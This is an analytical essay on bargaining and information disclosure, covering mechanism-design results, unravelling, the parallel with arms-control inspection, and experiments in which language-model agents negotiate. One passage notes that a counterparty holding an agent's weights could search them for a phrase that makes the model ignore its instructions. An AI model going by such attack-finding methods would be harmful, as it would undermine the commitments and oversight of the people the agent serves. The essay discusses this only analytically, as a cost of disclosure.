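A buyer with a high value could pretend to have a lower one and pay less, so the rules must leave it enough of the gain from trade that it has no reason to pretend. The same applies to a seller with a low cost. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If trade is to take place whenever it is worthwhile, the buyer and seller must each expect to gain at least 1/6 on average to be honest. But trade creates an average gain of only 1/6, so an outsider would have to pay the missing 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that this is the smallest subsidy that works.

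If everyone knows that the seller's cost is between 20 and 50 and the buyer's value is between 60 and 100, a fixed price of 55 always works and neither side needs to reveal anything. Problems arise when the parties cannot be sure that a gain exists. Even then, a fixed price can work if only a few separate values are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with equal probability. A price of 2, which either side may refuse, captures every worthwhile trade. No procedure can do this if there is even a small density of other values across the whole range from 1 to 4 for the seller and from 0 to 3 for the buyer.

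It also matters when the parties agree to the rules. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found rules that lead to honest reports and efficient outcomes without a subsidy, but a party that already knows its own value may expect to lose by taking part. Two firms might still agree to such rules before they know what a particular deal will be worth to them.

The theorem also assumes that neither party can prove its value. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that when parties can prove their values, there is no need to make lying unprofitable, so the efficient outcomes that the theorem rules out become possible. But a party with something to lose might not agree to provide the proof.

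### What the loss amounts to

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied a procedure in which a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade.

Suppose again that the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the buyer raises its bid a little, it becomes more likely to trade, but it also pays half of the increase in every case where it would have traded anyway. The seller faces the same choice in reverse. In lecture notes on the model, Liang, in *Auction Theory and Mechanism Design*, looks for an equilibrium in which each price is a straight-line function of the party's own value or cost, and finds that these effects balance when:

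- the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12
- the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4

The bid reaches the asking price only if *v* is at least *c* + 1/4, so the parties lose every deal worth less than 1/4.

The running case fits this model if each side thinks the other's limit could be anywhere from 0 to 140. The buyer with a limit of 100 bids 78.3, the seller with a cost of 40 asks for 61.7, and they trade at 70. But a buyer with a limit of 70 would bid 58.3, and the sale would fail even though it would have created a gain of 30.

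On the original scale, trade is worthwhile in 1/2 of all cases but happens in only 9/32, so 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail. The loss in money is much smaller because the deals that fail are the least valuable ones. Completed deals create an average gain of 1/2, so the expected gain is 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64. The maximum is 1/6, so the parties realise 27/32 of the possible gains, or 84 per cent. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this case.

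A fixed price, which each side can only accept or refuse, does nearly as well. At a price of 1/2, the parties realise 75 per cent of the possible gains while revealing almost nothing. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that the loss is at most half of the possible gains whenever the median cost is below the median value. For an agent's owner, a fixed price is the better choice if disclosure would cost the owner more than the owner's share of the gains that the fixed price misses.

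Confiding in a go-between has a cost too. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed how a broker that controlled the trade would maximise its own profit. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independently and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the broker would let them trade only when the value exceeded the cost by at least 1/2. This realises half of the possible gains from trade, and the broker keeps half of those gains.

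If both sides could prove their values and had agreed to split every gain evenly, each would expect 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with 0.070 from sealed prices. A buyer with value *v* would expect *v*²/4 under mutual proof and, if *v* is at least 1/4, (*v* − 1/4)²/2 from sealed prices. Buyers with values above about 0.85 would therefore do worse under mutual proof. With sealed prices, they seldom miss a sale, and the seller's asking price does not depend on how much they value the item. On the scale from 0 to 140, the 0.85 threshold is about 120, so the buyer with a limit of 100 would gain from mutual proof.

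In real markets, private information may account for only part of the gains lost in bargaining. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* examines about 265,000 negotiations over used cars that followed wholesale auctions. It reports that between 17 and 24 per cent of pairs failed to trade when a deal would have benefited both, which lost 12 to 23 per cent of the available gains. The best result possible with private information was close to the best possible without it, and actual bargaining fell short of both. Better bargaining might therefore have recovered much of the loss without further disclosure.

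### Silence and costly conflict

Failed talks over a used car leave both sides with what they had, but failure in other disputes can do damage. James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight at all, since war destroys lives and resources and some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that states have private information, for instance about their military strength, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is that they may be unable to commit to a peaceful division.

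DiGiovanni and Clifton use a model of this kind, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. The second country has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war if its army is strong and a 30 per cent chance if it is weak, but the first country does not know which it is. The second country would expect to gain 60 from war if strong and 20 if weak, so it would accept no less than that in a settlement.

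The first country makes a single offer. If it offers 60, the other side always accepts and it keeps 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the other side is weak, but a strong other side goes to war, which leaves the first country with an expected 20. The low offer is better on average unless the other side is more than two-thirds likely to be strong. A strong country will therefore often have to fight, and the two countries will end up with a total of 80 instead of 100. The strong country cannot prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak country would say the same to get 60 instead of 20.

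Proof of strength would prevent the war, but the first country would then offer exactly the 60 that the strong country already expected from fighting. The first country would get all of the 20 saved by avoiding war. As in the final price offer example, the party that discloses needs some bargaining power to benefit. An agent with a strong case faces much the same problem when negotiating the settlement of a lawsuit.

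### Unravelling

If a party can prove a fact, its silence may reveal that fact. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), analysed this for sellers who know how good their products are. A seller with a good product proves it, so buyers treat silence as a sign of a bad one. This process, called unravelling, can lead almost everyone to disclose.

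A buyer's limit can unravel in the same way. Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's limit is 60, 80 or 100, each equally likely. The price is halfway between the seller's cost and the seller's best estimate of the limit. A buyer that proves a limit of 60 pays 50, and one that proves a limit of 80 pays 60. A silent buyer's price depends on which other buyers stay silent.

| Who proves its limit | Average limit of silent buyers | Price for a silent buyer |
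|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 60 |
| A buyer with a limit of 60 | 90 | 65 |
| Buyers with limits of 60 and 80 | 100 | 70 |

If no other buyer offers proof, a buyer with a limit of 60 can cut its price from 60 to 50 by proving its limit. Once such buyers do so, the seller infers that a silent buyer has a limit of 80 or 100 and raises the price for silent buyers to 65. A buyer with a limit of 80 then prefers to prove it and pay 60. Only buyers with a limit of 100 stay silent, and they pay 70. A seller that understands these incentives can work all this out in advance, without going through a sequence of negotiations.

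The buyer with a limit of 100 reveals nothing but still pays 10 more than it would if nobody could prove anything, while the low-limit buyer pays 10 less. So an agent that can prove its limit cannot assume that staying silent will keep that limit private.

Unravelling depends on a low-limit buyer gaining something by proving its limit. If the seller could make a final offer, a buyer that proved a limit of 60 would have to pay 60 and would gain nothing, so it would have no particular reason to be the first to offer proof.

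### When silence survives

DiGiovanni and Clifton cite several reasons unravelling can fail. One, which they trace to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Jovanovic (1982), is that proof costs money. Suppose that in the example above a proof costs the buyer 12. A buyer with a limit of 60 gains only 10 if proof lowers its price to 50, and a buyer with a limit of 80 can save at most 10, the difference between 70 and 60. Neither would recover the cost of the proof, so neither offers it. The seller therefore learns nothing from silence, and the price stays at 60, even for the buyer with a limit of 100.

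Another explanation, from Dye (1985) and Shin (1994), is that the seller may not know whether the buyer could have proved anything. Suppose only half of all buyers can prove their limits, and the seller cannot tell which half. Buyers with limits of 60 and 80 do so when they can. The rest stay silent, as does every buyer with a limit of 100, so the average limit among silent buyers is 85 and the price is 62.5. If 90 per cent of buyers could offer proof, the average would be 95 and the price 67.5. The price silent buyers pay therefore rises as proof becomes more common. Keeping its limit secret might add little to the price an agent pays today, but considerably more once most agents come with standard verification tools.

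A party may also stay silent because proving its claim would expose something its counterpart could exploit. For example, a country might be unable to show inspectors its army without also revealing a weak point.

Even free, reliable and harmless proof does not always lead to disclosure. The seller in the example could be suspicious of silence because no buyer wanted to be taken for the type with a limit of 100. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, Hagenbach and colleagues showed that full unravelling is guaranteed if there is no cycle of types that would each like to pass for the next. If two types each want to pass for the other, the counterpart has no obvious worst case to assume when it hears nothing.

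### A contest in which both sides stay silent

Two rivals for the same prize can also do better by keeping quiet. *Information sharing in contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2010) studies the all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays its bid. This auction models research races, advertising battles and contests for public contracts, where the losers cannot recover their effort. Two agents that each spend resources preparing a proposal for the same customer would be in a similar position.

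Each firm privately knows what winning is worth to it. Suppose this value *s* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither firm reveals its value, each spends *s*²/2 and the firm with the higher value wins. A firm with value *s* wins with probability *s*, so its expected profit is *s* × *s* − *s*²/2 = *s*²/2.

If one firm proves its value and the other stays silent, the silent firm gives up when its own value is low enough, which helps the firm that disclosed. But a silent firm with a higher value can use its rival's disclosed value to choose its spending. The firm that disclosed has to vary its own spending at random to avoid being predictable. By the paper's equations, its expected profit is *s*e^(−1/*s*), where e is about 2.718.

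| Value of winning | Expected profit if silent | Expected profit after disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.068 |
| 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.229 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.368 |

The strongest firm loses the most from disclosure. When a firm with a value of 1 proves its value, the rivals it scares off are mostly those it would have beaten anyway.

Silence is also better if the rival has disclosed. When both values are known, a firm earns the difference if its own value is higher, and nothing otherwise. A silent firm can guarantee itself the same by spending as much as the rival's value whenever its own is higher, and it sometimes earns more. Kovenock and colleagues conclude that independent disclosure is strictly dominated, meaning that a firm does worse by disclosing than by staying silent, whether or not its rival discloses.

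The result changes if the firms can agree that neither shares information unless both do. With private values, sharing then leaves each firm's expected profit unchanged, at 1/6 in the uniform example. It reduces each firm's average spending from 1/6 to 5/36, but the firm with the lower value now sometimes wins, which cancels out the saving. If the prize is worth the same to both firms and each knows only part of what determines that value, even a joint agreement is unattractive, because the firms compete away the whole profit once they have pooled their information.

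Kovenock and colleagues also found an equilibrium with full disclosure when firms decide whether to disclose after learning their values. A firm responds to a rival's silence by assuming the worst and spending aggressively, so the silent firm cannot profit by hiding. But each firm is then indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so even a small cost of providing proof would make it prefer silence.

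## When a commitment cannot be shown without showing the rest

A buyer's agent may be able to prove its commitment only by letting the seller inspect the agent, which may also reveal what the item is worth to the buyer. This is joint disclosure, in which an agent cannot show its commitment without also showing other private information. The agent can gain the benefit of a visible commitment only by accepting the disadvantage of exposing that information.

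In the running case, suppose the buyer's agent has a price cap of 60 that nobody can change or evade. A seller that inspects the agent finds the cap and also learns that the item is worth 100 to the buyer. The cap still protects the buyer, as Schelling's bet did, because the seller must either sell for 60 or lose the sale. It sells for 60, and the buyer gains 40.

Exposure costs the buyer something only if at least one of these conditions applies:

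- The cap may fail.
- The cap leaves some terms of the deal open.
- The cap does not cover later deals or dealings with third parties.
- The inspection exposes a flaw that someone can attack.
- The seller committed itself before the inspection.

### Why the parts may not come apart

Joint disclosure can arise even with a system prompt, although its text can be redacted line by line. If a buyer blacks out the line that says what the good is worth to it and shows only the line that sets the price cap, another hidden line might cancel the cap, for example by allowing the agent to go higher when talks are about to fail. To rule this out, the seller has to read the whole prompt or rely on someone who has.

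The problem is harder with a model's weights. The seller may want them in order to check that the model keeps to its cap under pressure. If the owner has trained the model further on its own past deals, the weights may reveal what the owner has been willing to pay. Even without that training, they contain the model's habits and flaws. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that sharing all the parameters of a neural network could expose exploitable information if the network "lacks cleanly separated modules".

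Researchers have begun to look for such modules. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a small language model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. They looked for a split in which the model needs only a few pieces to process any given text, and tested whether the other pieces were unnecessary by removing them in the combinations most likely to change the model's output. Many of the pieces had a recognisable function, and editing one by hand changed how the model predicted emoticons. The pieces often spanned several of the units that the network's designers had built in, so an owner could not simply hand over one of those units.

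The model had only 67 million parameters, and some pieces that the method had classed as unimportant could still change its output drastically when removed together. After about 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of removals, the difference between the model's original and altered predictions was 0.83, on a scale where identical predictions score 0. After 320 steps it was 40.2. A seller that receives only the "important" pieces needs to know that the withheld ones cannot affect the cap, though Bushnaq and colleagues may be right that understanding a model does not require complete robustness.

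A set of weights can also be split in more than one way. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone do not show which split matches what the model does, so they use the model's activations to choose one. They tested this on one weight matrix in each of several models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which have billions of parameters. A language model was given five passages, four of which activated the same piece of the matrix, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62 per cent of the time for Gemma and 57 per cent for Qwen, while guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. With the earlier method from Bushnaq and colleagues, it did about as well as guessing on both, although the developers of the newer method made this comparison themselves.

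Cao and colleagues also removed the pieces of the Qwen matrix that most affected a chosen feature, a pattern of activation linked to a recognisable topic. This was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, but the change in the chosen feature was still only about 5 per cent as large as the change in other features.

The pieces in these two papers handle things like repeated names, closing brackets and news organisations. A tendency to keep to a price cap under pressure probably depends on many such pieces, and neither paper tries to isolate a tendency of that kind. On this evidence, the owner of a large model cannot yet hand over the part that contains a commitment and show that the rest is irrelevant to it.

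### A cap that may fail

A cap can fail because the model concedes under pressure or because the owner replaces the agent. A seller that knows the buyer's value can then ask for a price close to that value. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), a theoretical paper about revealing evidence, starts from a similar situation, in which a party that sets the terms and knows the other's type leaves the other with no more than its outside option.

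Suppose the seller charges 95 if the cap fails, so the buyer gains 5. If the cap holds with probability *h*, the buyer's expected gain from showing everything is 40*h* + 5(1 − *h*). This is more than the 30 it would gain without disclosure only if *h* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

The numbers are illustrative, and the threshold depends on how much the seller can charge when the cap fails.

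| Price if the cap fails | Buyer's gain if the cap fails | Probability of holding above which disclosure pays |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 1/2 |
| 90 | 10 | 2/3 |
| 95 | 5 | 5/7 |
| 100 | 0 | 3/4 |

If the price only went back to 70, the buyer would lose nothing by showing the cap. Even if the seller could take the buyer's whole gain, showing the cap would still be worthwhile if it held more than three quarters of the time.

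These thresholds assume that the seller learns whether the cap holds before it settles on a price. If it must decide before knowing, and a refusal ends the talks, it can accept 60 and gain 20, or demand 95 and gain 55 if the cap fails. Accepting is better only if the seller puts the probability that the cap will hold above 7/11 (about 64 per cent). If the most it could get were 70, that threshold would be one third.

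Revealing the value therefore makes the same cap less convincing. Suppose the seller thinks the cap has a 50% chance of holding. The seller accepts 60 if it doesn't know the buyer's value but demands 95 if it does, in which case the buyer gets either no deal or a gain of 5.

### What a cap leaves uncovered

A seller that cannot raise the price may be able to reduce what the buyer gets for it. Suppose the price is 60 and the item is worth 100 to the buyer, including 25 for a warranty that costs the seller 5 to provide. A seller that doesn't know the buyer's value might keep the warranty for fear of losing the sale. If the seller knows the value, it can drop the warranty, because the buyer would still pay 60 for an item worth 75. The buyer then gains 15 instead of 40, and it would have gained 30 if it had disclosed nothing. The owner could include the warranty in the commitment, but it would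 have to think of every such term in advance.

The seller also keeps the information after the deal. If the buyer needs the same item again next month and has no cap for that purchase, it may gain 40 now and 5 later, for a total of 45. Without disclosure it would have gained 30 each time, for a total of 60. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, note that revealing a trade secret can do harm even years later. The seller could also tell other sellers what the buyer is willing to pay, and a cap that covers only this purchase wouldn't restrain them.

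Finally, the seller may already have committed itself. Suppose it uses a program that demands 95 from a buyer if it can see that the buyer's value is 100, and settles for 70 if it sees nothing. If a buyer with a firm cap of 60 opens its agent to this program, it gets no deal. If a buyer without a cap keeps its agent closed, it pays 70 and gains 30. To influence the seller, the first buyer would have had to show its cap before the seller adopted the program.

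### A weak point that the buyer cannot hide

DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of two countries on the brink of war also has a version with joint disclosure. As before, the second country expects 60 from war if its army is strong and 20 if it is weak. If the first country thinks a strong army and a weak one are equally likely, it offers 20, and the second country fights if its army is strong.

Suppose the second country also has a weak point in one of two places. The first country doesn't know which, and it won't attack on a guess because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Inspectors could confirm the second country's strength, but they would also find the weak point, and the second country would lose 20 if it were attacked there.

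A strong country that admits inspectors will receive an offer of 60, accept it and then lose 20 to the attack. That leaves it with 40, less than the 60 it expects from fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out and war follows. Refusing inspectors does not show that a country is weak, because a strong country has the same reason to refuse.

Even a minor weak point would keep a strong opponent silent. The first country keeps everything that peace saves, so a loss of 1 from exposure would be enough. If the two sides instead evenly split the 20 saved by avoiding war, the strong country would receive 70, but the attack would leave it with 50, which is still less than it expects from fighting. It would then disclose only if it lost less than 10 from exposure, or if the first country had to commit beforehand not to attack.

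An AI agent's weak point could be a phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions. A seller with the weights could search for one on its own copy before the talks begin. The inspection would then undermine the commitment that the buyer wanted to prove. Suppose a cap of 60 would hold 80 per cent of the time in ordinary bargaining but only 60 per cent against a seller that has studied the weights. If the price is 95 when the cap fails, the buyer's expected gain from disclosure falls from 33 to 26, less than the 30 it would gain by keeping the agent closed.

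Firms can face the same difficulty with trade secrets. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) derives conditions under which parties that can make certifiable statements will reveal all their private information. In one of its counterexamples, which DiGiovanni and Clifton cite, a firm does not want to reveal a secret technology that gives it an advantage, so its other private information stays hidden too, and the result is inefficient.

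Jansen (2012) studied two competing firms, each of which can freely copy any technology the other shares. A firm that shares its technology signals that it is a strong competitor, but it also gives the technology to its rival. In equilibrium at most one firm shares anything. If the two firms are likely to have similar technologies, there is an equilibrium in which neither does.

### A price that reveals its reasons

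A commitment can reveal private information even if no one inspects the agent. Suppose a seller with cost *c* posts a fixed price for a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller's average profit at price *p* is (*p* − *c*)(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = (1 + *c*)/2. A buyer that sees a price of 0.7 can work backward to a cost of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4.

Canetti and colleagues use a posted price of this kind to show that committing in public can reveal a trade secret. In more complicated sales, the published rules could also reveal how much stock the seller has, how much it can produce or whether it is trying to maximise revenue.

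A buyer's cap can reveal the buyer's value in the same way. Suppose the buyer with a value of 100 thinks the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the buyer sets a cap *L* and the seller accepts whenever *L* covers the cost, the buyer's expected gain is (100 − *L*)*L*/100, which is highest when *L* is 50. Even if the buyer's program contains only the rule "accept any price up to 50", a seller that knows how the buyer chose the cap can double it to get the buyer's value.

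The inference works only if the other side knows what the price-setter believed and that it chose the most profitable price. Rounding makes the inference less precise. If a seller rounds its price to the nearest tenth, a price of 0.7 shows only that its cost is between 0.3 and 0.5. Rounding lowers the seller's expected profit by at most 0.0025, which is 4 per cent if its cost is 0.5. Canetti and colleagues propose a stronger remedy, which uses cryptography to hide the pricing rule.

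If the price is firm, a buyer that works out the seller's cost still has to pay 0.7. The leak matters if the price turns out to be negotiable, if the parties deal again or if a competitor sees the price.

### How far the comparison with arms control goes

States face joint disclosure when they negotiate limits on weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why rival states keep arming although both would save money by agreeing not to. It argues that inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state could use the information to win a war or an arms race. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, there is no agreement. In the model, this happens because the inspecting state cannot bind itself not to exploit what it learns, and some agreement would always be possible if inspections gave it no military advantage.

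Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a stark example. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and could have passed them what inspectors found. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections of these sites, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Similarly, if a buyer refuses to let a seller inspect its agent, the seller could conclude that the agent has no real price cap, when the buyer is only hiding how much the good is worth to it.

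Exposure can also harm a state by weakening an ally's trust in it. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. British ministers feared that France would then lose faith in Britain's promise, under the Treaty of Locarno, to protect it against Germany.

Arms negotiators sometimes found ways to verify a commitment without exposing other secrets. Battleships were large and took years to build, so states could count one another's from outside, and the naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspections. In bargaining, a seller can likewise check a penalty contract held by a third party, like Schelling's bet, without inspecting the agent. For the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the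 banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. A similar test for an AI agent would show only whether its price cap holds. But the sensor relied on a detectable difference between banned and permitted missiles, and nobody has yet found an equally reliable sign of a price cap in a large model's weights.

The comparison is weaker for enforcement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that cheats may lose the benefits of an agreement that would otherwise continue, so even imperfect inspections can deter cheating. In a single sale, the parties have no future agreement to lose, so the cap has to hold without that deterrent. Firms that trade with each other repeatedly are closer to the arms-control case.

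A failed disclosure also matters less in a simple price negotiation than in arms control. States that cannot agree on inspections may end up in an arms race or a war. In the running case, a buyer that keeps its agent closed still gains 30, only 10 less than with a cap that worked perfectly.

Software also makes verification harder because an owner can replace an agent's prompt or weights seconds after an inspection. By contrast, a state that discovers an illegal battleship under construction has years to respond.

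Better inspection tools may not solve the problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technology that makes an agreement easier to monitor can also make espionage more effective. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. He warns that a series of harmless-looking compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the data and analyse it later with better tools. A seller could do the same with records of a buyer's agent. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and to let the inspected party check what the systems collected. He says that whether this could work against a hostile state is conjecture.

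Daley calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic", meaning that it helps identify what inspectors must see and what else they will learn, but does not show that rivals will want an agreement. He borrows an example from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). Missiles in fixed silos are fairly easy to distinguish from civilian equipment, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. A company's general-purpose model, which may negotiate purchases, answer customers and draft contracts, is more like the fermentation plant. A supplier that inspects it to check one price cap could learn about all that other work.

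## How current AI agents use information about each other

The earlier examples of losses assume that a seller that learns the buyer's limit uses it well. In experiments, language-model agents often don't, and some get worse terms with the information than without it. The result depends heavily on who makes the last offer and whether the agent has been trained to make money.

### How to measure the cost

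An experimenter can measure how much disclosure hurts an agent by changing only what each side can see and keeping the models, the market and the rules fixed. The buyer's loss from exposure is its gain when neither side knows the other's limit minus its gain when only the seller knows the buyer's limit. If both sides are informed at once, the buyer also learns the seller's cost, which may make up for the loss.

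The experimenter should measure agreement, total gains and each side's share separately. Suppose that the buyer in the running case keeps its limit private, closes 70 per cent of its deals and gets half of the 60 gain from each. Its expected gain is 21. If it reveals the limit, it closes 95 per cent of its deals but gets only 40 per cent of the gain, so its expected gain is 22.8. Disclosure leaves the buyer 1.8 better off on average, but an experimenter who looked only at completed deals would see a loss of 6 per deal.

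Small experiments can miss important costs of transparency. If a buyer's share varies between negotiations with a standard deviation of 0.3, an experiment needs about 560 negotiations per condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of 0.05, which is worth 3 in the running case. With 30 per condition, the change would have to be about 0.2 to be detected as reliably. Using the same deals in every condition reduces the number of negotiations needed, because differences between deals cancel out.

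### Ten models in three markets

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the main runs, copies of the same model bargained with each other under instructions to maximise their own gains. Agents received either no information about the other side, a coarse fact about it, or its exact values.

In the first market, agents bartered two resources, and the coarse fact was which resource the other agent preferred. One of the 90 markets shows how knowing exact values can lower the total gain. Agent A has two units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and two of Y. A unit of X is worth 5 to A and 55 to B, while a unit of Y is worth 95 to A and 45 to B. If they swap two X for two Y, A gains 180 and B gains 20, which is the largest total possible. If B gives only one Y for the two X, B gains 65 and A gains 85, but the total falls from 200 to 150. If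 B knows only which resource A prefers, it cannot be sure A would accept the second trade, but with A's exact values it can work out that A would still profit.

| Model | Share of possible barter gains with a ranking | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did better with rankings, and Grok 4.3 did better with exact values. In the table, exact values hurt the models that had found nearly all the gains without them and helped those that had missed many. In markets like the example, where B could gain more from lopsided trades, exact values led GPT-6 Sol to make more counteroffers that increased its own gain but reduced the total, up from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gain rose by 11.1 per cent of the possible total, and A's fell by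 22.5 per cent.

In the second market, a buyer and a seller haggled over one item, and the coarse fact was that a profitable price existed. Erdogan and colleagues scored each outcome by multiplying the buyer's gain by the seller's, then scaling the result so that an even split scores 1 and failed talks score 0. In the running case, a price of 70 would score 1, 90 would score 0.56 and 99 would score 0.07.

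With a limit of four messages, exact values raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93.3 per cent, but the average score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about what a 94–6 split would earn. With six messages, exact values raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80 to 100 per cent, while the score of its deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Seven of the ten models did better overall with exact values at six messages, counting failed talks as zero.

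The agent that opened the talks usually got more. When the talks are limited to two messages, one agent makes an offer and the other can only accept or refuse. GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer got 68.8 per cent of the gain when they knew only that a deal was possible, and 97.3 per cent when they knew the buyer's limit. Sellers that responded to an offer got 27.4 per cent and 0.4 per cent in the same two conditions. In the running case, knowing the exact values would move the price from 81 to 98 if the seller makes the offer, and from 56 to 40 if the buyer does.

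Longer talks weakened this effect for most models. With a six-message limit, GPT-5.1 sellers with exact values got 74.5 per cent when they opened and 32.6 per cent when they responded, although Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7 and 17.4 per cent. Because every message limit was even and the final message could only accept or refuse, the agent that opened also had the last chance to make an offer. GPT-5.1 used that chance in 17 of 30 talks when it had exact values, compared with 5 of 30 when it had the coarse fact, and 13 of those 17 offers demanded more than its previous one.

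The size of the available gain mattered too. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with one another. When the gain was 15 or less, exact values raised every pairing's score by 8 to 78 points out of 100, mainly because fewer talks failed. When the gain was above 35, as in the running case, all three pairings that included GPT-5.1 scored 13 to 28 points lower with exact values.

The third market was an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. A buyer and a seller traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Nine of the ten models achieved lower total gains with exact values than with rankings of the buyers and sellers. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 93.6 to 92.0 per cent.

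The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, but the buyers' bids no longer reached the sellers' asking prices. A buyer that knows the seller's cost is 40 might bid 45, while a seller that knows the buyer's value is 100 might ask for 95. They don't trade, although a trade would have created a gain of 60. Two simultaneous commitments can clash in a similar way, since neither side can revise its price after seeing the other's.

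Knowing the other agent's exact values helped more when barter was more complicated. With two resources, an agent that knows the other's ranking can guess a good trade. With ten, swapping everything that each side has in abundance achieves only 43 to 72 per cent of the possible gains, so the agents have to work out which swaps to omit. In that setting, exact values improved the best proposal for all ten models. Total gains rose for nine and barely changed for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent. The evidence comes from only six markets, each run twice with the resource names swapped. Still, it suggests that an agent negotiating a contract with many terms may lose more by hiding its priorities than one haggling over a price.

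Conversation can partly replace disclosure. When Erdogan and colleagues extended barter talks from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1 agents' total gains rose by 30.6 points if they started with no information about each other, but by only 2.8 points if they knew each other's exact values. They also had a third copy of the model act as mediator, proposing a trade for both sides to accept or reject. When the mediator saw the exact values, total gains came close to the maximum, although agents bargaining directly in the same markets did better with rankings than with exact values.

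### When only one side is exposed

Erdogan and colleagues also ran price negotiations in which one agent saw both limits and the other saw only its own. When the seller made the only offer, all ten models gained more as sellers if they alone knew the buyer's limit than if both sides knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer made the only offer, nine of the models gained nothing as sellers from knowing the buyer's limit, and some did worse. A seller that can only accept or refuse has little use for that information. In longer negotiations, the effect varied between models, and an informed agent that moved second could end up with less than its uninformed counterpart.

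These runs resemble a leak more than a disclosure, because the prompt did not tell the exposed agent what the other agent knew. A buyer that had revealed its limit on purpose could prepare for a harsh offer. The exposed buyer also loses the assurance that a profitable price exists, so the seller's extra gain does not exactly measure how much the buyer lost from exposure alone.

The one-sided auctions avoided both problems. Every agent had the rankings and knew which side also had the exact figures. In 15 markets with each of four models, the side with the exact figures always got a larger share of the gains than it had with rankings alone. But the informed agents also learned the exact figures of their rivals on the same side, so the exposed side's smaller share was not entirely due to its own exposure.

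In longer negotiations, exposure can even appear to help an agent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested all four combinations of informed and uninformed agents in talks of up to six rounds, with both sides submitting offers at the same time. An uninformed agent knew only a range for the other's limit. The table gives each exposed agent's average share of the gain, counting failed talks as zero.

| Model | Buyer's share, neither informed | Seller knows the buyer's limit | Seller's share, neither informed | Buyer knows the seller's limit |
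|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% | 46% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% | 56% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% | 60% | 64% |

Every exposed agent did better than it did when its limit was secret. For buyers, the improvement would be worth between 9 and 11 in the running case. This is the opposite of what game theory predicts, and it calls for some caution because one sentence in the paper's description of its method swaps the labels for the two one-sided conditions. If that sentence were correct, the informed side would have gained instead. The rest of the paper, including its training runs, uses the labels as in the table.

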